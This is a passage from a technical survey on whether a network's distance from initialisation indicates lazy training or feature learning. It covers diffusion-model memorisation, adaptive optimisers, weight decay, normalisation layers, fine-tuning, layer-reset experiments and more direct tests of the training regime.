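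A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position. In a simplified model, each pixel is the output of one shared two-layer ReLU network, whose input is a fixed vector for that pixel's surroundings. Neighbouring pixels have overlapping surroundings, so their vectors are similar. If the vectors for two pixels are 10 degrees apart, the weights move 1.44 to brighten both pixels by 1, and 7.56 to brighten one by 1 and darken the other by 1, the same distances as for the two nearby training inputs considered earlier.

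Pure noise requires each pattern about equally often, which gives a root-mean-square distance of 5.4. This is almost four times as far as the weights must move for a uniform patch. None of these distances depends on width.

The sharp contrast also takes longer to learn. By the time gradient descent has fitted 99% of the uniform pattern, it has fitted only about 15% of the contrast. Stopping early can therefore remove noise from a picture, but it also removes fine detail that varies just as quickly from one pixel to the next.

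### Diffusion models as regression

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, it receives a noisy version of each example,

$$x_t=s_tx_0+\sigma_tz,$$

where $x_0$ is the clean example, $z$ is random normal noise, and $s_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the amounts of signal and noise. To generate new data, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually.

The generating process needs the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data. It points towards more likely examples. Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024), in *Neural Network-Based Score Estimation in Diffusion Models*, use the identity

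$$\text{score}(x_t)=\frac{s_t\,\mathbb E[x_0\mid x_t]-x_t}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

Only the expected clean example $\mathbb E[x_0\mid x_t]$ is unknown. A network can learn it by predicting clean examples from noisy ones with squared loss. This method, called denoising score matching, lets researchers apply the theory of lazy regression to diffusion models.

Unlike in classification, a perfect fit to a finite training set makes a diffusion model reproduce that set. Suppose the only training examples are $-1$ and $1$, and the model receives a value of 0.2 with a noise level of 0.3 and no shrinking of the signal. The best prediction for this training set is 0.98, very close to the nearer example, $1$. As the noise level falls, such a model sends every sample to a training example, so useful models must stop short of a perfect fit.

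### Proofs for wide diffusion models

Han and colleagues study a two-layer ReLU network with the neural-tangent multiplier $1/\sqrt m$ and frozen output weights of $\pm1$. Its neurons start in pairs that cancel, so the initial output is zero. They prove that gradient descent on this network stays close to regression with the fixed starting kernel if the network is wide enough.

The required width contains a factor of $(dn)^6$. For 1,000 examples in 10 dimensions, this factor alone is $10^{24}$. The theory also requires bounded data, and it needs an early stopping rule because the clean examples are noisy targets for $\mathbb E[x_0\mid x_t]$.

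Strasman, Surendran and Le Corff (2026), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Score-based Generative Models*, extend this approach to SGD with a fresh example at each step, and to unbounded data whose extreme values are rare. They use the same multiplier and again train only the hidden weights. Part of their error bound comes from the difference between the finite network's kernel and its infinite-width limit. Its main width-dependent factor is

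$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log m+\log(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. For $d=10$, leaving out $\delta$, this factor is about 0.10 at a width of 10,000 and 0.01 at a million.

Their network and step sizes also limit how far the weights can move. The length of the full gradient does not grow with width as long as the inputs and prediction errors stay bounded. The learning rate after $k$ steps is proportional to $1/(k+1)$, so the path length grows at most as the logarithm of the number of steps. The bound on the L2 distance therefore does not depend on width, while each neuron moves by order $1/\sqrt m$.

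Both papers support lazy training only in this specially designed network. Strasman and colleagues used a deep diffusion model to compare ways of weighting the loss at different noise levels, so their experiment does not test whether wide practical models follow a fixed kernel.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) write in *First Learn, Then Memorize* that "the weights barely move" in the lazy infinite-width limit, without specifying a norm. Under the neural-tangent parameterisation, this is correct for individual weights and for the relative distance, but not for the total L2 distance.

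### Memorisation in both regimes

The time at which a diffusion model starts to copy its training data is a poor test of laziness. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained image and text models on datasets of different sizes. The models first produced new samples and began to copy only later, after a number of steps that grew roughly in proportion to the number of training examples $n$.

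Lazy training could explain why memorisation takes longer on larger datasets. To memorise, the model must learn a separate pull towards each of the $n$ training examples. Each example is only $1/n$ of the data, so the kernel eigenvalues for these local patterns fall as $1/n$, and learning them takes time proportional to $n$. The eigenvalues for patterns shared by the whole population do not shrink as the dataset grows.

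Favero and colleagues tested this account by training a two-layer ReLU network with 8,192 hidden neurons on random points in 64 dimensions, with the noise level fixed within each run. They compared a lazy initialisation with a mean-field initialisation, which allows feature learning.

| | Lazy | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation time against dataset size | proportional to $n$ | proportional to $n$ |
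| Memorisation time against noise level $\sigma$ | proportional to $1/\sigma$ | proportional to $1/\sigma$ |
| Multiplier in the standard theory | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1/m$ |
| Predicted distance in the linear model | 1 | about 90 |

The last row sets the lazy distance to 1 and uses the factor of $\sqrt m$ between the two multipliers. By this estimate, the two networks' weights should move very different distances, yet both networks followed the same law for memorisation. The comparison used a single width, so it cannot show how distance scales with width in either regime.

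The kernel argument suggests that the distance needed to memorise $n$ training examples grows as $\sqrt n$, the same rate as the lower bound for random labels in classification. In the linear model, the squared distance is found by dividing the squared size of each part of the target by its eigenvalue and summing the results. At a fixed noise level, the total size of the memorising part does not depend on $n$, but its eigenvalues fall as $1/n$. With 16 times as many examples, memorisation would therefore take 16 times as many steps and 4 times the distance.

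This estimate assumes that all the memorising patterns have the same eigenvalue. If the estimate holds, the distance measured for a diffusion model depends heavily on the stopping rule. A comparison across widths should measure distance when the validation loss is lowest and again after the model has begun to copy training examples, since the two distances reflect different tasks.

### A U-Net whose kernel changes

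Urfin and colleagues examined the tangent kernel of a practical architecture directly. Their theory holds the kernel fixed and uses several independent noisy copies of each training example. It predicts two groups of eigenvalues. The larger ones correspond to patterns shared across the dataset, and the smaller ones to the noise around individual examples. The model learns the shared patterns much sooner than the noise.

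They then trained a U-Net, a convolutional network widely used in diffusion models, on 256 CelebA faces with 8 noisy copies each. The eigenvalues moved up and down during training, so the kernel did not stay fixed, but the two groups remained and the gap between them became sharper. Meanwhile, the share of generated images that copied a training face rose from 0 to 86%.

A penalty that suppressed the smaller eigenvalues kept this share at zero for 10,000 steps, compared with about 50% without the penalty. This is good evidence that the smaller eigenvalues control memorisation. It also shows that a prediction from lazy theory can hold in a network that is learning features, so agreement with the theory is not evidence that the weights stayed close to their starting values.

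Memorisation times and kernel eigenvalues do not measure how far the weights move. Unlike the normalising-flow experiments of Shah and colleagues, the comparisons here therefore do not show whether that distance rises or falls as a practical GAN or diffusion model gets wider.

### What lazy diffusion models cannot learn

Lazy networks can fit their training data but may not be able to generate realistic samples. In *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) prove that when the number of examples grows in proportion to the data dimension $d$, a lazy diffusion model generates at most a Gaussian approximation to the data. It can learn how pairs of pixels vary together but loses any structure beyond the mean and covariance, such as separate clusters or sharp edges.

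The result applies to kernels that depend on two inputs through their inner product divided by $d$, as in wide fully connected networks. In high dimensions, independent inputs are almost perpendicular. For $d=3{,}072$ and centred inputs with entries of unit variance, the scaled inner product is typically about 0.018 for two independent inputs and about 1 for an input with itself. A smooth kernel is almost linear over the narrow range around zero where the values for independent inputs fall, so the model can learn only a linear rule for removing noise from new inputs.

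The curved part of the kernel still produces narrow bumps in the learned function near the training examples, and these can reduce the training loss to zero. The generating process almost never reaches these bumps, so a model can overfit its training objective without copying the examples. But it does not generalise well either, because at this stage its predictions on new inputs approach those for pure noise.

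Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues analyse kernels instead of weights, so they do not derive a distance from initialisation. Their limit still allows an indirect test, because if a fully connected diffusion model in this setting generates new samples with clear non-Gaussian structure, its training cannot have been lazy in the sense of the theorem.

The same test does not work for most image models, because they have a built-in spatial structure. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues name architecture, feature learning and low-dimensional data as possible ways around the limit. As an example of the first, Urfin and colleagues used the fixed kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network, keeping only its larger eigenvalues, to generate recognisable faces that were not copied from the training set. A convolutional diffusion model can therefore produce more than a Gaussian approximation even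 if its kernel never changes.

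## How do adaptive optimisers, weight decay and normalisation layers change the reading?

In current language model training, the distance from initialisation depends heavily on the training recipe. The Adam optimiser moves every weight by a similar amount at each step, so the distance grows with the number of weights unless larger networks use a lower learning rate. Weight decay gradually erases the starting weights, and normalisation layers let weights grow without changing the function the network computes. After a long run, the distance may be a poor guide to whether the network trained lazily.

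### Adam gives every weight a similar step

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If the gradient stays roughly the same from step to step, the ratio is close to $1$ or $-1$, and the weight moves by about the learning rate $\eta$ each step, however small its gradient is. For this reason, *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) simplifies Adam to sign descent, in which every weight moves by exactly $\eta$ each step.

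If $T$ such steps all point the same way, $p$ weights travel a distance of

$$D=\eta\,T\sqrt p.$$

If the direction of each step is random, the distance is about $\eta\sqrt{Tp}$. Both grow as $\sqrt p$ at a fixed learning rate.

This growth need not reflect any change in what the network learns. Suppose we double the number of weights by adding some with gradients a million times smaller than those of the rest. Gradient descent would hardly move the new weights, but Adam would move them as far as the others. The distance would rise by 41%, even though the new weights have almost no effect on the output. Adam would move the new weights less if their gradients were small enough to be comparable to $\epsilon$, the constant it adds to the denominator of its update to avoid dividing by zero.

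An $m$ by $m$ matrix has $m^2$ weights, so $T$ aligned steps move it by $\eta Tm$. A learning rate proportional to $1/m$ removes the factor of $m$. The table shows 10 aligned steps with a rank-one gradient, whose matrix of signs also has rank one.

| | $m=100$ | $m=10{,}000$, same $\eta$ | $m=10{,}000$, $\eta\propto1/m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Distance | 1 | 100 | 1 |
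| Relative distance, Frobenius | 10% | 100% | 1% |
| Relative distance, spectral | 50% | 5,000% | 50% |

The last column matches the earlier results for maximal-update scaling, in which the hidden vectors change substantially at every width. If the learning rate stayed fixed as width grew, the same steps would make the hidden vectors explode.

Adam also changes the earlier rule for rescaled weights. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) derives that multiplying the trained numbers by $m^\theta$ requires multiplying Adam's learning rate by $m^\theta$ rather than $m^{2\theta}$, because the size of an Adam step does not depend on the size of the gradient. The distance still grows by a factor of $m^\theta$.

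### Steps do not stay aligned with the inputs

The $1/m$ rule assumes that updates line up with a layer's inputs much better than its random starting weights do. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in LLaMA-architecture language models in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*. They divided the length of a layer's output by the product of the lengths of its weights and inputs, and did the same for each update. Theory predicts that, at the start of training, the value for updates is about $\sqrt m$ times the value for weights. In the experiments, this ratio quickly fell to about 1, whatever the width.

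Large batches help explain the fall. Each update combines contributions from all the tokens (pieces of text) in a batch, about a million in these experiments. For a given token, the contribution of any other token is weaker than its own by a factor of about $\sqrt m$, because random inputs are nearly perpendicular. A million random contributions add up to about 1,000 times the size of one, so at width $m = 1{,}000$ the other tokens together have about 32 times the effect of the token itself. Early in training, the gradients of different tokens point in more similar directions, so the updates remain aligned for a while.

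When the ratio is about 1, a given relative update in Frobenius norm produces the same relative change in the layer's output at any width. A relative update that shrinks with width therefore means that the features change less in wider networks, so the earlier calculation for hidden matrices under maximal-update scaling doesn't apply to these updates.

### Weight decay erases the starting weights

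AdamW, the version of Adam that most language-model developers use, also shrinks every weight by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\lambda$ is the weight-decay coefficient. Writing $U_t$ for the update at step $t$, Kosson and colleagues split the weights after $T$ steps into what remains of the start and what remains of the updates:

$$W_T=(1-\eta\lambda)^T\,W_0+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(1-\eta\lambda)^{T-t}\,U_t.$$

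With $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the product $\eta\lambda$ is 0.0001. After 100,000 steps, only about 0.005% of the starting weights remains. If the updates have no systematic overlap with the starting weights, the distance is then

$$D\approx\sqrt{\|W_0\|_F^2+\|W_T\|_F^2}.$$

Once weight decay has removed the initial weights' contribution, the distance from initialisation depends only on how large the weights were at the start and how large they are at the end. The final size depends largely on the training settings. Kosson and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which shrinkage from weight decay balances growth from the updates. For random, independent steps of size $\eta$ per entry and weight decay coefficient $\lambda$, the norm of an $m$ by $m$ matrix settles at about $m\sqrt{\eta/(2\lambda)}$.

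The next table shows the results of running this random-step model for 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate. The steps contain no information about the data, so the network learns nothing.

| Width and rule | $\eta$ | $\lambda$ | Starting weights left | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m=100$ | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.005% | 12 |
| $m=10{,}000$, same settings | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.005% | 714 |
| $m=10{,}000$, $\eta\propto1/m$ | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 90% | 32 |
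| $m=10{,}000$, $\eta\propto1/m$, $\lambda\propto\sqrt m$ | 0.00001 | 1 | 37% | 67 |
| $m=10{,}000$, $\eta\propto1/m$, $\lambda\propto m$ | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.005% | 100 |

At the larger width, the distance varies by a factor of more than 20 across scaling rules. In the last row, it almost equals the starting norm of 100, because the starting weights have decayed and the weights that replaced them have a norm of only 7. This relative distance of nearly 100% is therefore not evidence of strong feature learning.

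Recent work mostly favours the rule in the last row, which keeps $\eta\lambda$ constant as the network widens. *GQA-μP* (2026) argues that if the learning rate falls as $1/m$ and $\lambda$ stays fixed, weight decay has almost no effect in wide networks. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also scales $\lambda$ in proportion to width. Kosson and colleagues found that this rule let them reuse the best learning rate from a narrow network in a wide one, while a fixed $\lambda$ did not. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) instead recommends $\lambda\propto\sqrt m$, which kept the singular values of the trained matrices at the same scale across widths. None of these rules is designed to keep the distance from initialisation constant.

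In real training, unlike in the random-step model, successive gradients are correlated and the learning rate changes over time. Kosson and colleagues found that a similar model overestimated how long the weights take to reach equilibrium, so the influence of the starting norms may fade sooner in real networks than the random-step model predicts.

### Normalisation layers hide the size of the weights

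A normalisation layer rescales its input to a standard size, so doubling all the weights just before it leaves the function unchanged but moves the weights by their full norm. For an $m$ by $m$ matrix with $m=10{,}000$, that is a distance of 100.

Training can also lengthen these weights. Dukler, Gu and Montúfar (2020), in *Optimization Theory for ReLU Neural Networks Trained with Normalization Layers*, explain how this happens with weight normalisation, which divides each neuron's weight vector $v$ by its length and learns the scale separately. Changing the length of $v$ has no effect on the output, so the gradient is perpendicular to $v$. By Pythagoras, a gradient-descent step gives

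$$\|v_{t+1}\|^2=\|v_t\|^2+\eta^2\|\nabla_vL\|^2.$$

The vector's length can only increase. It grows because the steps have finite size, and would stay constant if they were infinitely small. If each step is 1% of the starting length, the vector is 41% longer after 10,000 steps, but the extra length doesn't affect the function.

Longer weights also turn less for a step of the same size. Glentis, Li and Hong (2026), in *MuonGS*, use this effect to limit how far weights can move relative to their size. They study Muon, an optimiser that replaces the averaged gradient matrix with one whose nonzero singular values all equal 1. For an $m$ by $m$ matrix without weight decay, they prove that between steps $s$ and $T$

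$$\frac{\|W_T-W_s\|_F}{\max(\|W_s\|_F,\|W_T\|_F)}\le\sqrt m\sum_{t=s}^{T-1}\frac{\eta_t}{\|W_t\|_F}.$$

If the weights grow as fast as possible under Muon at a constant learning rate, the right-hand side for the second half of a long run is only about 0.69, regardless of the number of steps. If the norm is fixed, the right-hand side grows in proportion to the number of steps. The actual movement can be smaller than the bound because steps can partly cancel. The bound is uninformative above 2, because the left-hand side can never exceed that value.

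Muon also changes how the relative distance scales with width. Its steps usually have full rank, with a Frobenius norm of $\eta\sqrt m$ and a spectral norm of $\eta$. At a fixed learning rate, the size of each step relative to the starting matrix is therefore independent of width in both norms. Gradient descent's updates are low-rank, so their relative size cannot stay constant in both norms as width grows.

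For weights just before a normalisation layer, dividing the initial and final weights by their norms before subtracting them removes the irrelevant change in length and compares only their directions. A change in length can matter for weights that have no normalisation layer after them. Dividing by the norms also doesn't undo the effect of weight decay. Once the initial weights have decayed away and the final weights are unrelated to them, the two directions are nearly perpendicular, and the distance between them is about 1.41 at any width.

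### Noisy gradients add movement over time

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, measured distance from initialisation in a 44-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 using SGD with momentum. Before the learning rate fell, the distance grew roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps for every batch size. If distance is proportional to that logarithm, going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps multiplies it by 1.33, compared with 3.2 for a random walk on a flat surface.

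Hoffer and colleagues explained the slow growth in distance as a random walk over a rugged loss surface. To move further, the weights must cross higher barriers, and the time needed to cross a barrier rises exponentially with its height. If barrier height grows in proportion to the distance travelled, the distance grows as the logarithm of time. As evidence, they moved the starting weights in 1,000 random directions and found that the typical change in loss grew linearly with distance, as the random-walk explanation requires.

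However, logarithmic growth does not require noise. In later work, which Hoffer and colleagues discuss, Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent produces it in logistic regression when a straight boundary can separate the classes. The weights keep growing along one direction. We therefore cannot tell from the shape of the curve alone which of the two explanations applies.

Batch size affects the noise and the number of steps in a pass through the data. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that small-batch runs end 3 to 10 times as far from initialisation as large-batch runs. Hoffer and colleagues attributed the lower accuracy of large-batch training to its smaller number of steps. On the 44-layer network, increasing the batch from 128 to 4,096 lowered validation accuracy from 92.8% to 86.1%. Matching the number of steps and adjusting the learning rate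 and batch normalisation raised it to 93.1%. But *The Limit of the Batch Size* (2020) found that longer training at huge batch sizes did not bring a 50-layer network to the target accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset.

The effect of noise on the width trend depends on the optimiser. On a flat loss surface, the noise in $T$ SGD steps with learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$ moves the weights by about $\eta g\sqrt{T/B}$, where $g$ is the typical length of the gradient for one example. In the neural-tangent parameterisation, $g$ does not grow with width, so neither does this distance. With Adam, the noise moves the weights by about $\eta\sqrt{Tp}$, where $p$ is the number of parameters, so at a fixed learning rate noise alone can make larger networks move further.

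### Evidence from language-model pretraining

In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020), Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues examined 104 saved versions of T5-base, a transformer language model with 220 million parameters. The norm of its encoder weights, excluding the embeddings, grew as the square root of the number of training steps. Since the distance from initialisation is at least the final norm minus the starting norm, that distance must have grown too.

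The updates were nearly perpendicular to the weights. The cosine of the angle between them briefly rose to about 0.15 and then fell towards zero. If each perpendicular step has about the same length, Pythagoras' theorem implies that the norm of the weights grows as the square root of the number of steps, as observed. Merrill and colleagues also found that successive checkpoints pointed in almost the same direction, and took this as a sign that the direction was converging. But similarity between neighbouring checkpoints does not prove that the direction has settled, because a random walk would show it too. The cosine between a random walk's 100th and 101st checkpoints would be about 0.995, while the cosine between its 10th and 100th would be only 0.32.

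T5-base used AdaFactor, an adaptive optimiser related to Adam. In small transformers trained with AdamW for one pass through the data, the norm still grew at a typical weight decay of 0.01, but stronger decay could prevent it. These results describe growth over time and do not show how distance changes with width.

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) compared networks of different widths under maximal-update scaling. In language models trained on Wikipedia text, the loss, individual predictions and attention patterns became more alike as the networks widened. The language models needed a width of about 4,000 to match an infinitely wide network for a full pass through the text, while a width of about 128 was enough on a simple image task. The narrower language models fell behind later in training.

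The comparison covers only the functions the networks compute. Networks of different widths can compute similar functions even if their weights have moved different relative distances, because under this scaling the relative Frobenius distance of a hidden matrix can fall with width while the features change by the same amount.

Dey and colleagues extended the scaling rules to depth. A transformer adds the output of each block of layers to a running hidden vector. With $L$ blocks, they multiply each block's output by $L^{-\alpha}$ and compare $\alpha=1/2$ with $\alpha=1$, which they call CompleteP. They define laziness by the error of the linear approximation rather than by distance. In a toy model with two weights per block, each weight changes by order $L^{\alpha-1}$, and the ratio of the nonlinear to the linear part of the resulting change in the hidden vector is of the same order. With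 100 blocks, this ratio is about 10% for $\alpha=1/2$ and of order 1 for $\alpha=1$.

In the toy model, the squared movements of all $L$ blocks add up to order $L^{2\alpha-1}$. The distance from initialisation is the square root of this sum, so it stays constant with depth for $\alpha=1/2$ and grows as $\sqrt L$ for $\alpha=1$. The starting norm grows as $\sqrt L$ in both cases, so the relative distance falls with depth only for $\alpha=1/2$, the rule that becomes lazy. The relative distance correctly distinguishes the two regimes here, but the calculation covers a single update without weight decay.

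In Dey and colleagues' experiments with models of 2 to 128 layers, only CompleteP kept the best learning rate stable as depth increased. It also needed about 12% less computation than ordinary maximal-update scaling for the best-shaped models with 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters. Dey and colleagues do not report how far the weights moved.

### Fine-tuning starts from trained weights

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained language model on a smaller, more specific dataset, so the natural starting point for measuring distance is the pretrained weights. *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (2020) found that fine-tuning for 100 to 10,000 steps on language-understanding tasks left the weights close to that starting point. The angle between the old and new weights and the sum of the absolute changes were both much smaller than for two independent random initialisations. Across tasks, the displacement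 grew with the number of steps, so the closeness partly reflects short training.

In *SPDF*, Thangarasa, Gupta and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small (125 million parameters) and GPT-3 XL (1.3 billion) to generate text from tables. The larger model's weights rotated less in almost every layer. Thangarasa and colleagues suggest that larger models learn better representations during pretraining and so need less adjustment.

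This experiment does not isolate the effect of size. The larger model was also pretrained on about ten times as much text, 26 billion tokens instead of 2.5 billion. It is unclear from the discussion of the result whether both models were fine-tuned with the same optimiser and learning rate. Developers often choose smaller learning rates for larger models, and a smaller learning rate could produce the same result.

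A smaller angle also does not guarantee a smaller L2 distance. If typical weights are the same size in both models, the larger model's norm is about 3.2 times the smaller's, so its weights move a shorter distance only if they turn by less than 1/3.2 of the smaller model's angle. For small angles, the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) that Thangarasa and colleagues report is proportional to the square of the angle, so the larger model's cosine distance would have to be less than a tenth of the smaller's. With Adam at the same learning rate and the same number of similarly aligned steps, the larger model would move 3.2 times as far but turn by the same angle.

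*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) treats the learning rate as the main control on how far the weights move. In its experiments with 30-million-parameter models, random weight changes of a fixed size did more damage to models that had pretrained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to these models. The same displacement can therefore affect two networks of the same width differently, depending on the weights it starts from.

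The fine-tuning method also affects how far the weights move. LoRA, for example, freezes the pretrained matrices and trains a low-rank addition to each one. On reasoning tasks, *NormTune* (2026) found that LoRA and two similar methods changed the weights much less than full fine-tuning did, especially in the early layers. The paper measures the change in the complete weight matrix, which makes the methods comparable. LoRA's addition is the product of two smaller trained matrices, and measuring the change in those instead would give a different distance.

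## Does a short distance prove that a network is lazy?

No, and a long distance does not prove that a network has learned features. A ReLU network can reorganise its hidden layer while its weights move by about 1% of their starting norm, and a model that is linear in its weights is lazy however far they move. The effect of a movement depends on which layer moves and how large that layer's weights were at the start. Distance is still useful if one measures it at several widths and checks it against a more direct test, such as the change in the tangent kernel.

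### Long distances without new features

A two-layer network is linear in its output weights, so if training changes only those weights, the kernel stays constant and the linear expansion is exact. Suppose a single hidden unit produces a value of 1, its output weight starts at 1, and the target is 1,000. The weight must move by 999 to fit the target, yet training is still lazy by the definition of Chizat and colleagues.

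The growth of weights under cross-entropy, described earlier, can also add distance without new features. Suppose the same model is trained with very small steps on one example of the positive class, with an output weight that starts at zero and the loss $\log(1+e^{-a})$. The model classifies the example correctly as soon as $a$ is positive. The weight has moved by 4.6 at time 100 and by 9.2 at time 10,000, but the predicted class and the kernel are the same at both times.

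When all layers train, such growth changes the kernel, but not necessarily the features. Doubling every weight in a two-layer ReLU network without biases gives a relative distance of 100%. The outputs and all entries of the kernel become four times as large, and no neuron switches on or off. Strictly speaking, this network has left the lazy regime, because its linear expansion predicts outputs only three times as large, but its hidden layer separates the inputs exactly as before.

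### The balance between layers

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved the training of a two-layer network with one linear hidden unit, $f(x)=a\,w\cdot x$. Multiplying $a$ by some number and dividing $w$ by the same number leaves this function unchanged. As a result, with very small steps and equal learning rates, training keeps the balance

$$\delta=a^2-\|w\|^2$$

at its starting value. The kernel matrix of the training set is

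$$K=X\left(a^2I+ww^\top\right)X^\top,$$

where each row of $X$ is one training input. The first term comes from training $w$ and the second from training $a$.

To compare kernels before and after training, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, define the kernel distance

$$S=1-\frac{\langle K_0,K_T\rangle}{\|K_0\|_F\,\|K_T\|_F},$$

where the angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. It is zero if the two kernels differ only by a constant factor.

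The table gives three networks that start with the same function, $aw=(0,1)$, and learn the same target, $(1,0)$. The inputs have two uncorrelated dimensions of equal size. The overall scale $|a|\,\|w\|$ is 1 in every case, and $a$ ends at its starting value.

| | Large $a$ | Balanced | Large $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting $a$ | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Starting $w$ | (0, 0.1) | (0, 1) | (0, 10) |
| Final $w$ | (0.1, 0) | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
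| Distance | 0.14 | 1.41 | 14.1 |
| Relative distance, whole network | 1.4% | 100% | 141% |
| Relative distance, $w$ alone | 141% | 141% | 141% |
| Kernel distance | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Residual left by the linear solution | 0.01% | 40% | 71% |

For the last row, we take the shortest displacement for which the linear expansion fits the target, apply it to the real network, and measure how much of the starting residual remains.

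The network with a large $a$ is lazy because a small change in $w$ has a large effect on its output, and the constant $a^2$ dominates its kernel. In the network with a large $w$, training first adjusts $a$, which can only change the function along the starting direction of $w$. To fit the target, $w$ must then turn, which happens about 10,000 times more slowly than the first network fits its target. Kunin and colleagues call this delayed rich learning. Someone who stopped the run before the turn would see an almost constant kernel and conclude that the network was lazy.

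The distance of the whole network puts the three cases in the right order, but the relative distance of $w$ is the same in all of them. Absolute distance is also unreliable when the scale of the weights varies. Suppose a balanced network starts with $a=0.001$ and $w=(0,0.001)$ and learns the target $(0.01,0)$. It ends with $a=0.1$ and $w=(0.1,0)$, so it moves 0.14, the same distance as the lazy network in the table. But this is about 100 times its starting norm, its kernel has become 10,000 times as large, and the kernel distance is 0.20.

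Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, extended the solution to two-layer linear networks with many hidden units and outputs. They assume that the two weight matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$, initially satisfy $W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top=\lambda I$, a condition that training also preserves. At $\lambda=0$ the network learns features whatever its overall scale. With equal numbers of inputs and outputs, it becomes lazy as $\lambda$ grows large in either direction. A network with more inputs than outputs becomes lazy only for large positive $\lambda$, and one with more outputs than inputs only for large negative $\lambda$. In these two cases, a large $\lambda$ of the opposite sign delays feature learning.

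The lazy networks in this family still learn something about the task, even though their kernel stays constant. The layer with small weights aligns with the structure of the data, as $w$ does in the first column of the table, but it is too small to affect the kernel. Dominé and colleagues call this the semi-structured lazy regime. When they taught such a network a new feature for one item, it could extend that feature sensibly to related items if the small weights were in the first layer.

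The regime of a wide network depends on its output scale as well as its balance. Kunin and colleagues point out that neural-tangent and mean-field networks start with the same distribution of balances across neurons, centred on zero, although neural-tangent networks are lazy and mean-field networks learn features.

### Short distances with new features

With a ReLU, the first network in the table is no longer lazy. Its weight vector turns by 90 degrees, so the neuron switches on or off for half of all input directions. For inputs spread evenly around a circle, the kernel distance is now about 0.65 instead of zero, although the distance from initialisation is still 0.14 and the relative distance 1.4%. A single ReLU neuron cannot fit most targets, but a network can contain many neurons of this kind.

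Kunin and colleagues observed this in wide two-layer ReLU networks that learned from data generated by a much narrower network. They varied the overall scale of the weights and the balance between the hidden and output weights. When the scale was small and the output weights were large compared with the hidden weights, many neurons quickly changed the set of inputs on which they were active, while the parameters moved little. These networks also had the lowest test loss. At the same small scale but with larger hidden weights, the parameters had to move farther to fit the data, and the features changed late.

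The effect also appears beyond toy problems. Kunin and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic and made the starting weights smaller in its embedding, the layer that turns each symbol into a vector. The embedding held less than 6% of the parameters, but this change greatly shortened the delay between memorising the training examples and solving new ones.

### Resetting one layer at a time

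If distance measured how much training had changed a layer's role, resetting the layers that moved farthest should increase test error the most. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) tested this in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* by resetting one layer of a trained network to its saved starting values, leaving the other layers unchanged, and measuring the test error without further training.

In a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST, only the first layer was very sensitive to this reset. But replacing any layer with new random values reduced accuracy to chance. The rest of the network had adapted to each layer's particular initial values, even where training that layer hardly mattered.

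Zhang and colleagues compared the damage with each layer's L2 distance divided by the square root of its number of weights. They also recorded the largest change in any single weight.

| Network | Link between L2 distance and damage |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | none obvious |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | layers that moved less were safer to reset |
| ResNet50, plain | weak |
| ResNet50 with weight decay and batch normalisation | unclear |

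VGG16 and ResNet50 are convolutional networks with 16 and 50 layers. In VGG16, the largest change in any single weight was misleading because it was high in upper layers that were safe to reset. These comparisons use colour maps rather than correlation coefficients, so they show only roughly how well distance predicts damage.

Width had a clearer effect. In fully connected networks on MNIST, resetting the layers above the first did less harm as the network widened. The trend was weaker on CIFAR-10, a harder task. In residual networks, resetting a single block often raised the error only slightly. For a 152-layer network on CIFAR-10, the average error rose from 8.54% to 8.74%. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reproduced the differences between layers on ordinary images.

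Resetting all the safe layers at once usually failed, though resetting a careful choice of about half the layers sometimes worked. A network that is linear in its weights could also fail this way. If five layers of a lazy network each supply a fifth of the change in the output, resetting one leaves 80% of the change, which is often enough for the correct class to still score highest, but resetting all five leaves none. The reset test shows which layers' training the predictions depend on, but cannot by itself identify the regime.

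The final distance from initialisation can understate how far weights moved during training. In a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay and batch normalisation, some layers were further from their starting values after the first epoch than at the end of training.

### More direct tests

The table compares four tests that follow from the definitions of the two regimes, together with a newer measure.

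| Test | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the tangent kernel | a gradient over all $p$ parameters for each example and output | can miss a change in a few directions |
| Agreement with the linearised model | a second training run | does not show which features changed |
| Change in hidden activations | running the examples through the network | depends on the norm and on weight growth |
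| Share of ReLU switches | running the examples through the network | ignores changes in size; needs ReLUs |
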